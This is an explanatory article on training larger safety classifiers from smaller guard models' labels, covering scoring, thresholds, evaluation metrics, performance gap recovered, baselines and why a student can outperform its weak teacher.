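# Training a larger safety classifier on a smaller model's labels and data

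## Safety classifiers and the idea of weak-to-strong training

A safety classifier, or guard model, judges whether text breaks a content policy. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use guard models to screen users' prompts, chatbot replies and social media posts. Guard models tend to be small and usually learn from labels that people or larger models supply. But a small guard model can also label or write text to train a larger model. Alignment researchers hope this will produce weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a student trained only on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than the teacher. Several experiments come close to testing this for safety classifiers, but no fully controlled test with modern moderation models appears to have been published.

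### What goes in and what comes out

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a typical design (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023). Its input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories describing what each allows and forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The same model labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, under criminal planning, with only the wording of the instruction changed.

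A chatbot's reply often makes no sense without its prompt. For example, whether a reply offering "the recipe" is safe depends on what the user asked to make. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard for chatbot replies, therefore uses the prompt as context but scores only the reply, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is never given the written policy. It learns roughly what the policy prohibits from thousands of labelled examples, and has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy and the content together, so a developer can edit the rules without retraining. With a traditional classifier, the labeller in effect sets the policy, even when the labeller is a small model with blind spots.

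Most capable language models can classify text for safety, though imperfectly, if the prompt contains the policy and the text. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the *base model* is the larger model before it trains on the teacher's output, whether or not it already follows instructions. The *prompted base* is the same model used as a classifier through a written instruction alone.

A bare yes or no hides how close the call was, but the model's probabilities still contain that information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Google's guard models in *ShieldGemma* (2024) answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a policy, and in the simplest setting the score is

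$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No" and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.75. The full formula has two adjustable constants: a temperature that sharpens or flattens the scores, and a small term that pulls them towards one half. The published evaluation uses values at which neither has any effect.

### From a score to a decision

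To turn a classifier's score into a decision, someone must pick a threshold, the score at which the system starts to flag content. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice at Meta, which is to estimate the probability that the content violates the policy, then choose the threshold on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) to meet a target for errors or cost. A system can have more than one threshold. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43. Of the remaining prompts, it sends those for which no class gets a probability above 0.55 to review and allows the rest. An alternative setting lowers the 0.43 to 0.35, which catches more harmful prompts but also stops more harmless ones.

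A lower threshold is stricter, and how strict a classifier should be depends on where it is used. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlexGuard* that X permits consensual adult content if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities restrict it. Their model scores severity from 0 to 100, with default cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. Alibaba's guard models, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), instead use a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

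Deciding when to flag a reply is harder if the classifier scores it while the chatbot is still writing. A single threshold applied to every token is triggered by isolated high scores, while a rule that requires a long run of high scores cannot catch a harmful reply of two words. *HaloGuard 2.0* flags a reply when one token scores very high or when two tokens in a row score above a lower threshold.

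To see what a threshold buys, take an invented test set of 1,000 posts, 100 of which violate the policy. At some threshold a classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really violate the policy, 80 out of 125, or 0.64. The *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted posts that it flags anyway, 45 out of 900, or 0.05. *F1* combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

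$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

Plain accuracy here is 93.5%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a classifier which never flags anything would get 90%.

All of these numbers are measured at a single threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen violating post scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, with ties counting half. Calculating AUROC requires the individual scores, so it can't be done from the table alone. Suppose three violating posts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two permitted posts score 0.4 and 0.1. The violating post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random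 scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*SafeRI* (2026) tests a classifier built on a nine-billion-parameter model with pairs of reply openings to the same prompts, one safe and one unsafe. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier reaches precision 0.885, recall 0.920 and F1 0.902. A balanced test like this overstates precision on a live service, where violations are rare. If the invented classifier screens 100,000 posts, still with 100 violations among them, its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. It still catches 80 violations, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 permitted posts, or 4,995, so its precision drops to under 2%.

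This is why operators often set an acceptable false-positive rate first and then measure recall. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) defines the production goal as recall at a small, preset false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) sets thresholds so that a classifier flags 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats.

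### Why the classifiers are small

A guard model may have to read every message a service handles, so its running cost grows with traffic, and users wait while it works. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three available Llama 2 models, mainly to keep it cheap to run. That model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with the smaller end meant for live filtering. Qwen3Guard ranges from 0.6 to 8 billion, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a classifier with 3 billion.

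Larger classifiers are still useful, usually as a second stage after a small one. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of compute in some launches. In areas such as biology, it first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, and the reasoning model reviews only what they flag. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier reads everything, uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. If the large model uses 3 units of compute per exchange, the pair averages 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of that. A more accurate large classifier would be worth having in that second position, or for labelling text that doesn't need to be judged in real time.

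Good labels for training a safety classifier are slow to get. Liu and colleagues describe policy staff who label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then train expert reviewers for a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold. A small guard model could label the same number of texts in minutes, but the labels would be worse. The case for weak-to-strong training depends on how much the worse labels harm the larger classifier trained on them.

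### Distillation, and turning it round

Training one model on another's output is an old technique, but normally the larger model teaches the smaller one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to get the accuracy of a large network, or a group of networks, from a model that needs little enough computation to serve many users. They run the large model on a set of examples, which don't need labels, and record the probability it gives to every possible answer. They then train the small model to reproduce these probabilities, called soft targets. Raising a temperature setting spreads the probabilities out, so that the small ones count for more in training. The small probabilities are useful because they show how plausible each wrong answer is. For example, a picture of a BMW looks slightly like a garbage truck and hardly at all like a carrot.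 A classifier that only chooses between safe and unsafe provides less of this information, though a target of 0.55 still shows that a post is borderline, which the label "unsafe" does not.

Guard models are themselves trained on other models' labels. Several Qwen models, including ones with 72 billion and 235 billion parameters, voted on labels for Qwen3Guard's training data, and a 32-billion-parameter model then helped correct errors. Anyone who uses the 0.6-billion-parameter version to train a larger model is therefore indirectly relying on labels from a model almost 400 times the size of that guard.

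A smaller model is not always weaker. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters and reason directly from the policy. Whether a teacher is weaker than its student therefore needs to be measured for each policy.

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gave the reversed case, in which the student is much more capable than the teacher, its name and its standard experiment. A small student succeeds if it matches its large teacher. A large student has to do better than its small teacher's labels, because otherwise it uses a lot of compute to reproduce a model that already exists and runs on less.

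Their procedure involves three models:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on trusted labels, that is, continue its training on the one task of interest. Then run it over examples that it did not train on. Its predictions, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*, and the small model is the teacher.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on trusted labels. This is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the labels are good.

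The first step uses held-out examples because a model tends to do unusually well on text it has trained on, and its labels for that text would make the teacher look better than it is. The experimenters then test all three models on the same test set, scored against trusted labels. The usual summary is the fraction of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. The experimenters have the right answers throughout but withhold them from the student. Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, none of which was content moderation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024) later applied the method to safety, toxicity and legal reasoning. On the safety and legal tasks, the teacher was GPT-2 small and the student was GPT-2 medium, both tiny by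 current standards.

The original work was motivated by the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, rather than by cheaper moderation. Developers align today's chatbots largely by having people rate their behaviour, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. A future system might write a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow, and people would then be the weak supervisors. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a plain-language account of the project, describes using a small model as a stand-in for the human and a large model as a stand-in for the more capable system. Burns and colleagues name safety classification as a task where human labels may stop being reliable, and they suggest that the method might one day produce superhuman safety classifiers for use in aligning other models.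 By safety they mean whether an AI system's behaviour endangers people's lives or well-being, which is broader than what a content policy covers.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two limits of its analogy between small models supervising large ones and people supervising models more capable than themselves. Small models may make different mistakes from people, and the large models had already been pretrained on a great deal of human judgement, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. The second limit matters less in moderation. A company that wants a better hate speech classifier has no reason to mind that the larger model learned most of what it knows from the internet, provided the small model's labels draw out that knowledge better than a written instruction would.

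### Labels and text

In that procedure, the small model only labels texts from existing datasets. A small model could also write new texts for the larger one to train on. People often call both the labels and the new texts "synthetic data", which can obscure which one an experiment tested.

Developers of guard models already separate writing the training examples from labelling them. For Llama Guard, Meta took prompts from an existing Anthropic collection, had a Llama model write the replies, and had in-house experts label the results. For ShieldGemma, language models wrote most of the raw examples, and three human raters voted on the label of each one selected for annotation. The raters were necessary because a model asked for a hateful message does not reliably write one, so using the request as the label would mark some harmless texts as harmful. For Qwen3Guard, models did much of the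 writing and labelling, in separate steps. Chatbots with safety training seldom write unsafe replies, so the Qwen team got those from a pretrained model without it, then had other models judge the text.

Some small guards can provide only labels. The main model in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reads a text in one pass and returns a label through a fixed output layer, so it cannot write training examples. A guard that began as a general language model may still be able to write them, though its specialised training may have reduced that ability.

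When the small model only labels the texts, any advantage the larger model gains over it has to come from how the larger model learns from flawed labels and from what it had already learned. If the small model also writes the texts, the larger model may improve because it trained on more kinds of harmful post, and it might have improved just as much if a person had labelled them. An experiment that changes both the labels and the texts cannot show which change caused the improvement.

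## Which comparisons show that the larger model improved

A larger model trained on a small classifier's output can improve in three senses. The student may be more accurate than its teacher, more accurate than the prompted base (the same large model given only a written instruction), or nearly as accurate as the ceiling (the same large model trained on trusted labels). Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

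Someone building a filter should first compare the student with the prompted base. The two are the same size, so they cost about the same to run, and the base is available without any labelling or further training. If the student is no more accurate than the base, the training achieved nothing. The student also has to be more accurate than the teacher, because the teacher is cheaper to run. The ceiling is mostly useful for judging whether better labels would be worth paying for.

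Alignment researchers care more about the ceiling, because they want to know how much of a capable system's ability weak supervision can bring out. Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling as a rough measure of the large model's full knowledge of the task. They give prompting less weight as a guide to the future because they suspect it benefits more than fine-tuning from test tasks that appeared in pretraining, though a moderation team can ignore that concern.

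### Putting numbers on it

Burns and colleagues' measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, and later papers such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same formula:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

All three scores must come from the same test and the same metric. A PGR of 0 means that the student scores the same as its teacher, 1 means that it matches the ceiling, and a negative PGR means that it is worse than its teacher. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would get 0.

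The prompted base does not appear in the formula. It needs a measure of its own, the *gain over base*:

$$\text{gain over base} = \text{student} - \text{prompted base}$$

Suppose that the teacher scores 0.80 on some test, the prompted base 0.86 and the ceiling 0.92. Here is how two possible students would compare:

| | Score | PGR | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0 | −0.06 |
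| Student B | 0.84 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Prompted base | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Ceiling | 0.92 | 1 | 0.06 |

Student A recovers two thirds of the gap and scores 0.02 higher than the base model. Student B recovers one third of the gap and scores 0.04 higher than its teacher, which counts as weak-to-strong generalisation by the usual definition. But Student B is worse than the model was before training, so a company would have done better to prompt the untrained model than to deploy Student B. The base model's own score gives a PGR of 0.50 here, so any student with a lower PGR has become worse through training.

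Something like student B has occurred in practice. In chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, some large students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than models of the same size with no puzzle training. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so the version without puzzle training was already a strong baseline.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores for its gpt-oss models before and after they were trained as safety classifiers. On an OpenAI moderation test from 2022, the 120-billion-parameter model went from 80.4% to 82.9% and the 20-billion-parameter model from 78.7% to 82.9%. On ToxicChat, another public test, they gained 2.6 and 4.0 points respectively. Student A's gain of two points over its base would therefore be fairly small but not unreasonable. These results show what dedicated training can add to a capable base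 model, but neither model learned from a smaller teacher.

Showing that the teacher's labels caused a gain over the base model requires control runs, which match the main training run except for one factor.

Many teams have some trusted labels, often the ones used to train the teacher, and could fine-tune the large model directly on those instead of on the teacher's labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the two approaches with the outperforming ratio, which divides the error of a large model fine-tuned on the small trusted set by the student's error. When the ratio is below 1, direct fine-tuning is more accurate and also takes less compute. A team with a few hundred good labels should run this comparison before using a small model to generate a hundred thousand less accurate ones.

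### Where PGR goes wrong

PGR depends on two scores that are independent of the student, and a change in either can shift it a lot. If the teacher in the example scored 0.60 instead of 0.80 and student A still reached 0.88, its PGR would rise from 0.67 to 0.88, even though the filter would be no better. The prompted base's PGR would also rise, to 0.81, so a high PGR with a very poor teacher may only mean that the large model could already do the task.

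The opposite problem arises when the teacher's and ceiling's scores are close, because the formula then divides by a very small number. Suppose the teacher judges 900 of 1,000 test posts correctly, the ceiling 910 and the student 905. The PGR is 0.5. Ten more correct answers from the student would raise it to 1.5, and ten fewer would lower it to −0.5. Chance alone often moves a score by ten posts on a test of that size. In the earlier example, where the gap between teacher and ceiling was 0.12, ten posts would change the PGR by only 0.08.

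A small loss can look just as dramatic when it is expressed as PGR. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students were less accurate than their teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption when the teacher had trained only on uncorrupted images. Suppose that such a student scores 67%, its teacher 68% and the ceiling 71.5%. The student is only one point worse than its teacher, but the PGR is about −0.29.

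EleutherAI trained on 25 datasets and left four out of its results because the teacher, student and ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, so there was no gap to recover. Burns and colleagues summarise their language tasks by the median performance gap recovered (PGR), which a few extreme values barely affect. The simplest precaution is to publish the raw teacher, student and ceiling scores next to the PGR.

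A student can also beat the ceiling, which is only the result of one way of training on one set of labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), which trains models to act in interactive tasks, a student trained on a weak model's attempts outscored a ceiling model trained on expert attempts. A PGR above 1 is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

Even a reliable PGR applies only to the models and dataset it was measured on. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to search for better ways of training a 4-billion-parameter student from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. On a task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the best method that two of the researchers could tune by hand reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best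 method then scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. But for anyone choosing a filter, the test on a production model is more informative. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

### Small teachers that are not weak

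"Weak" can mean small or inaccurate. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned small and large models from one family on the same kinds of task, and the large ones did better, so their weak models were usually both small and less accurate. In moderation, a small model can be more accurate than a large one if it was trained on many examples of exactly this kind of decision and the large one is a general assistant with no previous exposure to the policy.

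The model card for Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, updated in May 2026, has a good example. Zentropi makes classifiers that read a written policy along with the content. CoPE-A, its earlier model, has 9 billion parameters. CoPE-B is a fine-tuned version of a 26-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 4 family. The card gives F1 scores for both, and for the Gemma model before Zentropi's training:

| Policy area | CoPE-A (9B) | Gemma base (26B) | CoPE-B (26B) |
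|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Harassment | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Self-harm | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Sexual content | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Toxic speech | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Violence | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

On average, CoPE-A, the 9-billion-parameter specialist, beats a general model almost three times its size. If Zentropi had used CoPE-A to label training data for the Gemma base, the teacher would have been smaller than the student but more accurate. That is closer to ordinary distillation, where a model learns from a better one, so success would be much less surprising than in the cases that interest alignment researchers. CoPE-A's quality as a teacher would also depend on the policy, as it would be strong for sexual content and weak for drugs.

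The Gemma model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for each token, because it activates just eight of the 128 sub-networks in each layer. Zentropi says that it responds about as fast as an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model when it handles one request at a time. The larger classifier may therefore be faster than the smaller one, although it still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

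CoPE-B scores an average of 0.05 higher than its untrained base model and 0.01 higher than CoPE-A. The gain over the base comes from precision, which rises from 0.67 to 0.74 while recall stays at 0.90, so the trained model catches about as many violations and flags fewer permitted posts. The base model scores higher on drugs and sexual content.

CoPE-B does not demonstrate small-teacher training, because its labels came from what Zentropi calls a "4-pass LLM-assisted relabeling pipeline", and the card does not name the models in it. CoPE-A learned mostly from a larger model. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) labelled each text twice with a GPT-4-powered tool, using two differently worded versions of the same policy, and had people review the texts on which the two labels disagreed.

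The test set is also the developer's own. It shares no posts or policies with the training data, which rules out simple memorisation. But Zentropi relabelled the test set too, and if its labels have the same quirks as the training labels, a model trained by Zentropi will have learned those quirks, giving it an advantage over the base model. Some of the tests also look small. All 18 recall figures for drugs match rounded multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the drugs test has about 30 violating posts. If so, the base model's recall of 0.97 and CoPE-B's 0.90 differ by two posts.

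The older CoPE paper, by Chakrabarti and colleagues, shows how much the choice of test can matter. CoPE-A led by 11 to 17 points on the developers' internal hate speech test, with an F1 of 91% against 80% for ShieldGemma and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a public hate speech benchmark, it led by only one or two points, with 84% against 82% and 83%. Part of the difference is probably that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard have built-in categories, which put them at a disadvantage on the developers' custom policies.

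### Giving the prompted base a fair chance

Comparing the student with a poorly prompted base model makes training look more effective than it is. The student has learned from thousands of labels what the policy counts as a violation, how to format the answer and how often violations occur. A one-line instruction gives the base model none of this information, so a better prompt alone would produce some of the measured gain.

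The base model should at least get the full policy, carefully worded. Wen and colleagues gave theirs a highly optimised prompt that Anthropic already used for its pretrained models. The base model should also get a few labelled examples, since Burns and colleagues found that with five, the largest models came close to fine-tuned ones on many tasks. Whoever writes the prompt should choose it on separate validation data. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a model called Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems, uses the term "selection inflation" for the difference in score between the wording that looked best beforehand and the one that turns out best on the test items. Choosing the wording on the test items would raise the base model's score by about that much.

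The base model also needs its own threshold. A classifier can rank examples in nearly the right order and still give them scores on the wrong side of 0.5. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports a model with an AUROC of 0.940 whose F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.385 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.867 at a threshold chosen on validation data. If an experimenter tuned the student's threshold but left the base model's at 0.5, a difference that large could appear even if the student had learned nothing.

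The default threshold of 0.5 can also be unfair to the trained model. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had their best F1 at thresholds of around 0.1. Changing the threshold had little effect on a general 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, prompted without examples, which tended to flag too much. A comparison at 0.5 would therefore have understated the specialised guards' performance relative to the general model.

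Fine-tuning can shift the scores, so the best threshold for the base may be wrong for the student. Zentropi warns customers that CoPE-B is more confident than CoPE-A on average, and advises them to recalibrate old thresholds on a labelled sample of their own traffic. The teacher, the base, the student and the ceiling should each get its own threshold, chosen by the same rule on the same validation set.

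### Better ranking, worse decisions

AUROC avoids the threshold problem because it measures only whether violating posts score higher than permitted ones. But a working filter has to apply a threshold, and AUROC can be high even when F1 at that threshold is low. Suppose three violating posts score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three permitted posts score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags nothing, so its recall and F1 are 0.

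A better threshold fixes that example. In other cases the disagreement remains, because AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, while a filter operates at one. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) reports such a case on TREC, a set of questions to be sorted by type. The models had to detect questions for which none of the offered types was right. Each model used a threshold chosen on a small calibration set to catch as many of these questions as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the others. The model Laya had a higher AUROC than Jev, 0.865 against 0.846, but was worse for this use. On the test, Laya caught 33.9% of the questions it should have rejected and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the others, while Jev caught 45.0% and wrongly rejected 1.8%.

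*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies safety classifiers that stay fixed while the model underneath them changes. It counts a classifier as damaged if its false positives at the old threshold at least double or at least halve, regardless of any change in AUROC.

F1 depends on how common violations are in the test. A classifier that flags every post gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of posts that violate the policy. That is 0.67 when half the posts violate the policy and 0.18 when one in ten does. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore barely better than flagging everything on the first test but much better on the second, so a gain over the base model means little unless both scores come from the same posts.

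*Just Ask Jev* reports AUROC, F1 at a threshold of 0.5, and F1 at a threshold chosen on one part of the data and applied to the other. Together, these metrics help show where a gain comes from. If the student improves on its base only in F1 at 0.5, training may just have shifted the scores relative to that threshold, and choosing a new threshold would have had the same effect without any training. If AUROC also rises, the student has become better at distinguishing violations from permitted posts.

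For a live filter, the comparison should also report recall at the false-positive rate the operator can accept. This can rule out a base model that looks competitive on F1, particularly one that reasons before it answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, leaving almost no range for setting a threshold. When the allowed false-positive rate was 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

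## Why a student can be more accurate than its labels

Suppose that five posts say nearly the same thing and all violate the policy. The teacher labels each of them correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A student that treats the five posts as one kind of text will in effect follow the majority of the labels, which is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

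With eleven such posts, the majority label is right almost 99% of the time, so the student becomes more accurate than its labels without anyone correcting them.

Now suppose the teacher labels a post "safe" whenever it refers to self-harm by a euphemism. The majority label on such posts is wrong however many there are, and more labels only strengthen the wrong pattern. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake the teacher makes on a whole recognisable kind of text, whereas the mistakes in the first example are *scattered*. A student can therefore gain much more from one teacher than from another with the same accuracy.

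Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that when a model supplies the labels, no outside process corrupts them. A guard model gives some texts the wrong label, and would do so again if it relabeled them. Whether these errors are scattered depends on the student. They act like noise if they depend on quirks of the teacher that the student cannot detect in the text, but if the student can express them as a rule, it can learn that rule.

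Burns and colleagues tested this with labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Their teacher was a linear classifier trained on some of the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions. The student was a linear classifier with access to all of the features, so it could copy the teacher exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. Next they trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, and it became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so training had removed the random mistakes and left the systematic ones.

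They also made copying trivial on their language tasks by adding a sentence with the teacher's answer to every prompt. The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. When they put the wrong labels on the longest texts, students quickly learned the mistakes, but when they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. A guard model that mislabels long posts, or posts with a certain keyword, is therefore a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests.

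### Corrections and new mistakes

If there are only two possible labels, a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right. This gives an exact formula for the student's accuracy. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $p$ the share of the teacher's correct labels that the student agrees with, and $q$ the share of its wrong labels that the student disagrees with, all on the same test:

$$\text{student accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

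With $a = 0.80$, $p = 0.97$ and $q = 0.45$, the result is 0.776 + 0.090 = 0.866. On a test of 1,000 posts, the counts would be:

| | Student agrees | Student disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 776 | 24 | 800 |
| Teacher wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 886 | 114 | 1,000 |

The student copies more than half of the teacher's mistakes and agrees with it on 88.6% of posts, which is more often than the teacher is right. The student is still 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the teacher, because it corrects 90 of the teacher's mistakes and makes only 24 new ones.

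In this example, the student would match the teacher's accuracy by correcting 24 of the 200 mistakes, or 12%. A more accurate teacher is harder to improve on. If the teacher were 95% accurate and the student still disagreed with 3% of its correct labels, the student would make about 28 new mistakes and have only 50 to correct, so it would need to correct 57% of them to match the teacher.

The formula can also be turned round. Few experiments report $q$, but anyone who knows the student's accuracy, the teacher's accuracy and how often the two agree can calculate it:

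$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{agreement}}{2(1-a)}$$

Here the student has corrected a fraction 0.5 − 0.02/0.40 = 0.45 of the teacher's mistakes. A student whose accuracy is higher than its agreement with the teacher has corrected more than half of them.

The formula does not hold exactly for guard models that name a harm category, because a student can reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one. It does hold within any group of posts that get a yes-or-no label, and for violating posts it gives the student's recall. The teacher's recall on the euphemistic self-harm posts is zero, so the student's recall there equals $q$ for that group. This $q$ could also be zero, even if the student corrects 45% of the teacher's mistakes overall.

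### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their teachers very often, and the rate of agreement was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy. This can only happen if the mistakes students copy from their teachers outnumber the new ones they make, as they do in the table by 110 to 24.

More surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded all of them for matching the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do it. This held for the language tasks, the chess puzzles and the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. When training used a method designed to discourage copying, a few students agreed with the teacher less often than they were correct. By the formula above, those students corrected more than half of the teacher's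 mistakes.

The student also copied more of the teacher's mistakes as training went on. When it was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the patterns in the teacher's mistakes rather than memorising repeated examples. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the true labels.

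These students may have been unusually bad at imitating their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that their large models had not learned features useful for imitating small models, whereas future models trained on huge amounts of human text could be very good at imitating human supervisors. Similarly, a base model might be good at imitating a guard model if its pretraining data included many decisions by guard models.

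### Drawing out what the base model knows

A student can beat its teacher by averaging out scattered mistakes. It can also do so through *elicitation*, in which the base model already represents the concept and the labels only have to indicate which concept is wanted. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should already have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. Similarly, a large language model has been trained on threats, jokes about threats and news reports about threats. A few thousand labels may be enough to indicate that the wanted concept is "threat" rather than "mentions a weapon", even if a fifth of them are wrong.

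Some of the evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. Probes trained on trusted labels averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, and full fine-tuning on the same labels averaged 82%. When the experimenters first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on trusted ones, the probe reached 78%. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations.

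An image experiment addresses the concern that the large models' pretraining data already contained the answers. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on the test, labelled images to train a linear classifier built on DINO, a model pretrained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

If elicitation is the explanation, a student with too little pretraining should fail to outperform its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at different points in pretraining. Teachers with about a billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot replies was less harmful or more helpful, and the students learned to predict this from those labels. The earliest students were less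 accurate than their teachers. Later students were more accurate than their teachers, and then accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

The accuracy of a linear probe on each saved version predicted how well the student would perform, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. Part of this correlation is expected because the students were also evaluated through a linear layer on frozen activations. Still, training a probe on a few hundred trusted labels is an easy check to run before generating weak labels in bulk.

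Elicitation works less well for rules specific to one platform. Pretraining may teach a model what adult content is, but not whether a particular service allows it, so the model has to learn that from the labels. If the teacher marks every euphemistic self-harm post as allowed, the labels look the same whether the teacher fails to recognize such posts or the policy makes an exception for them.

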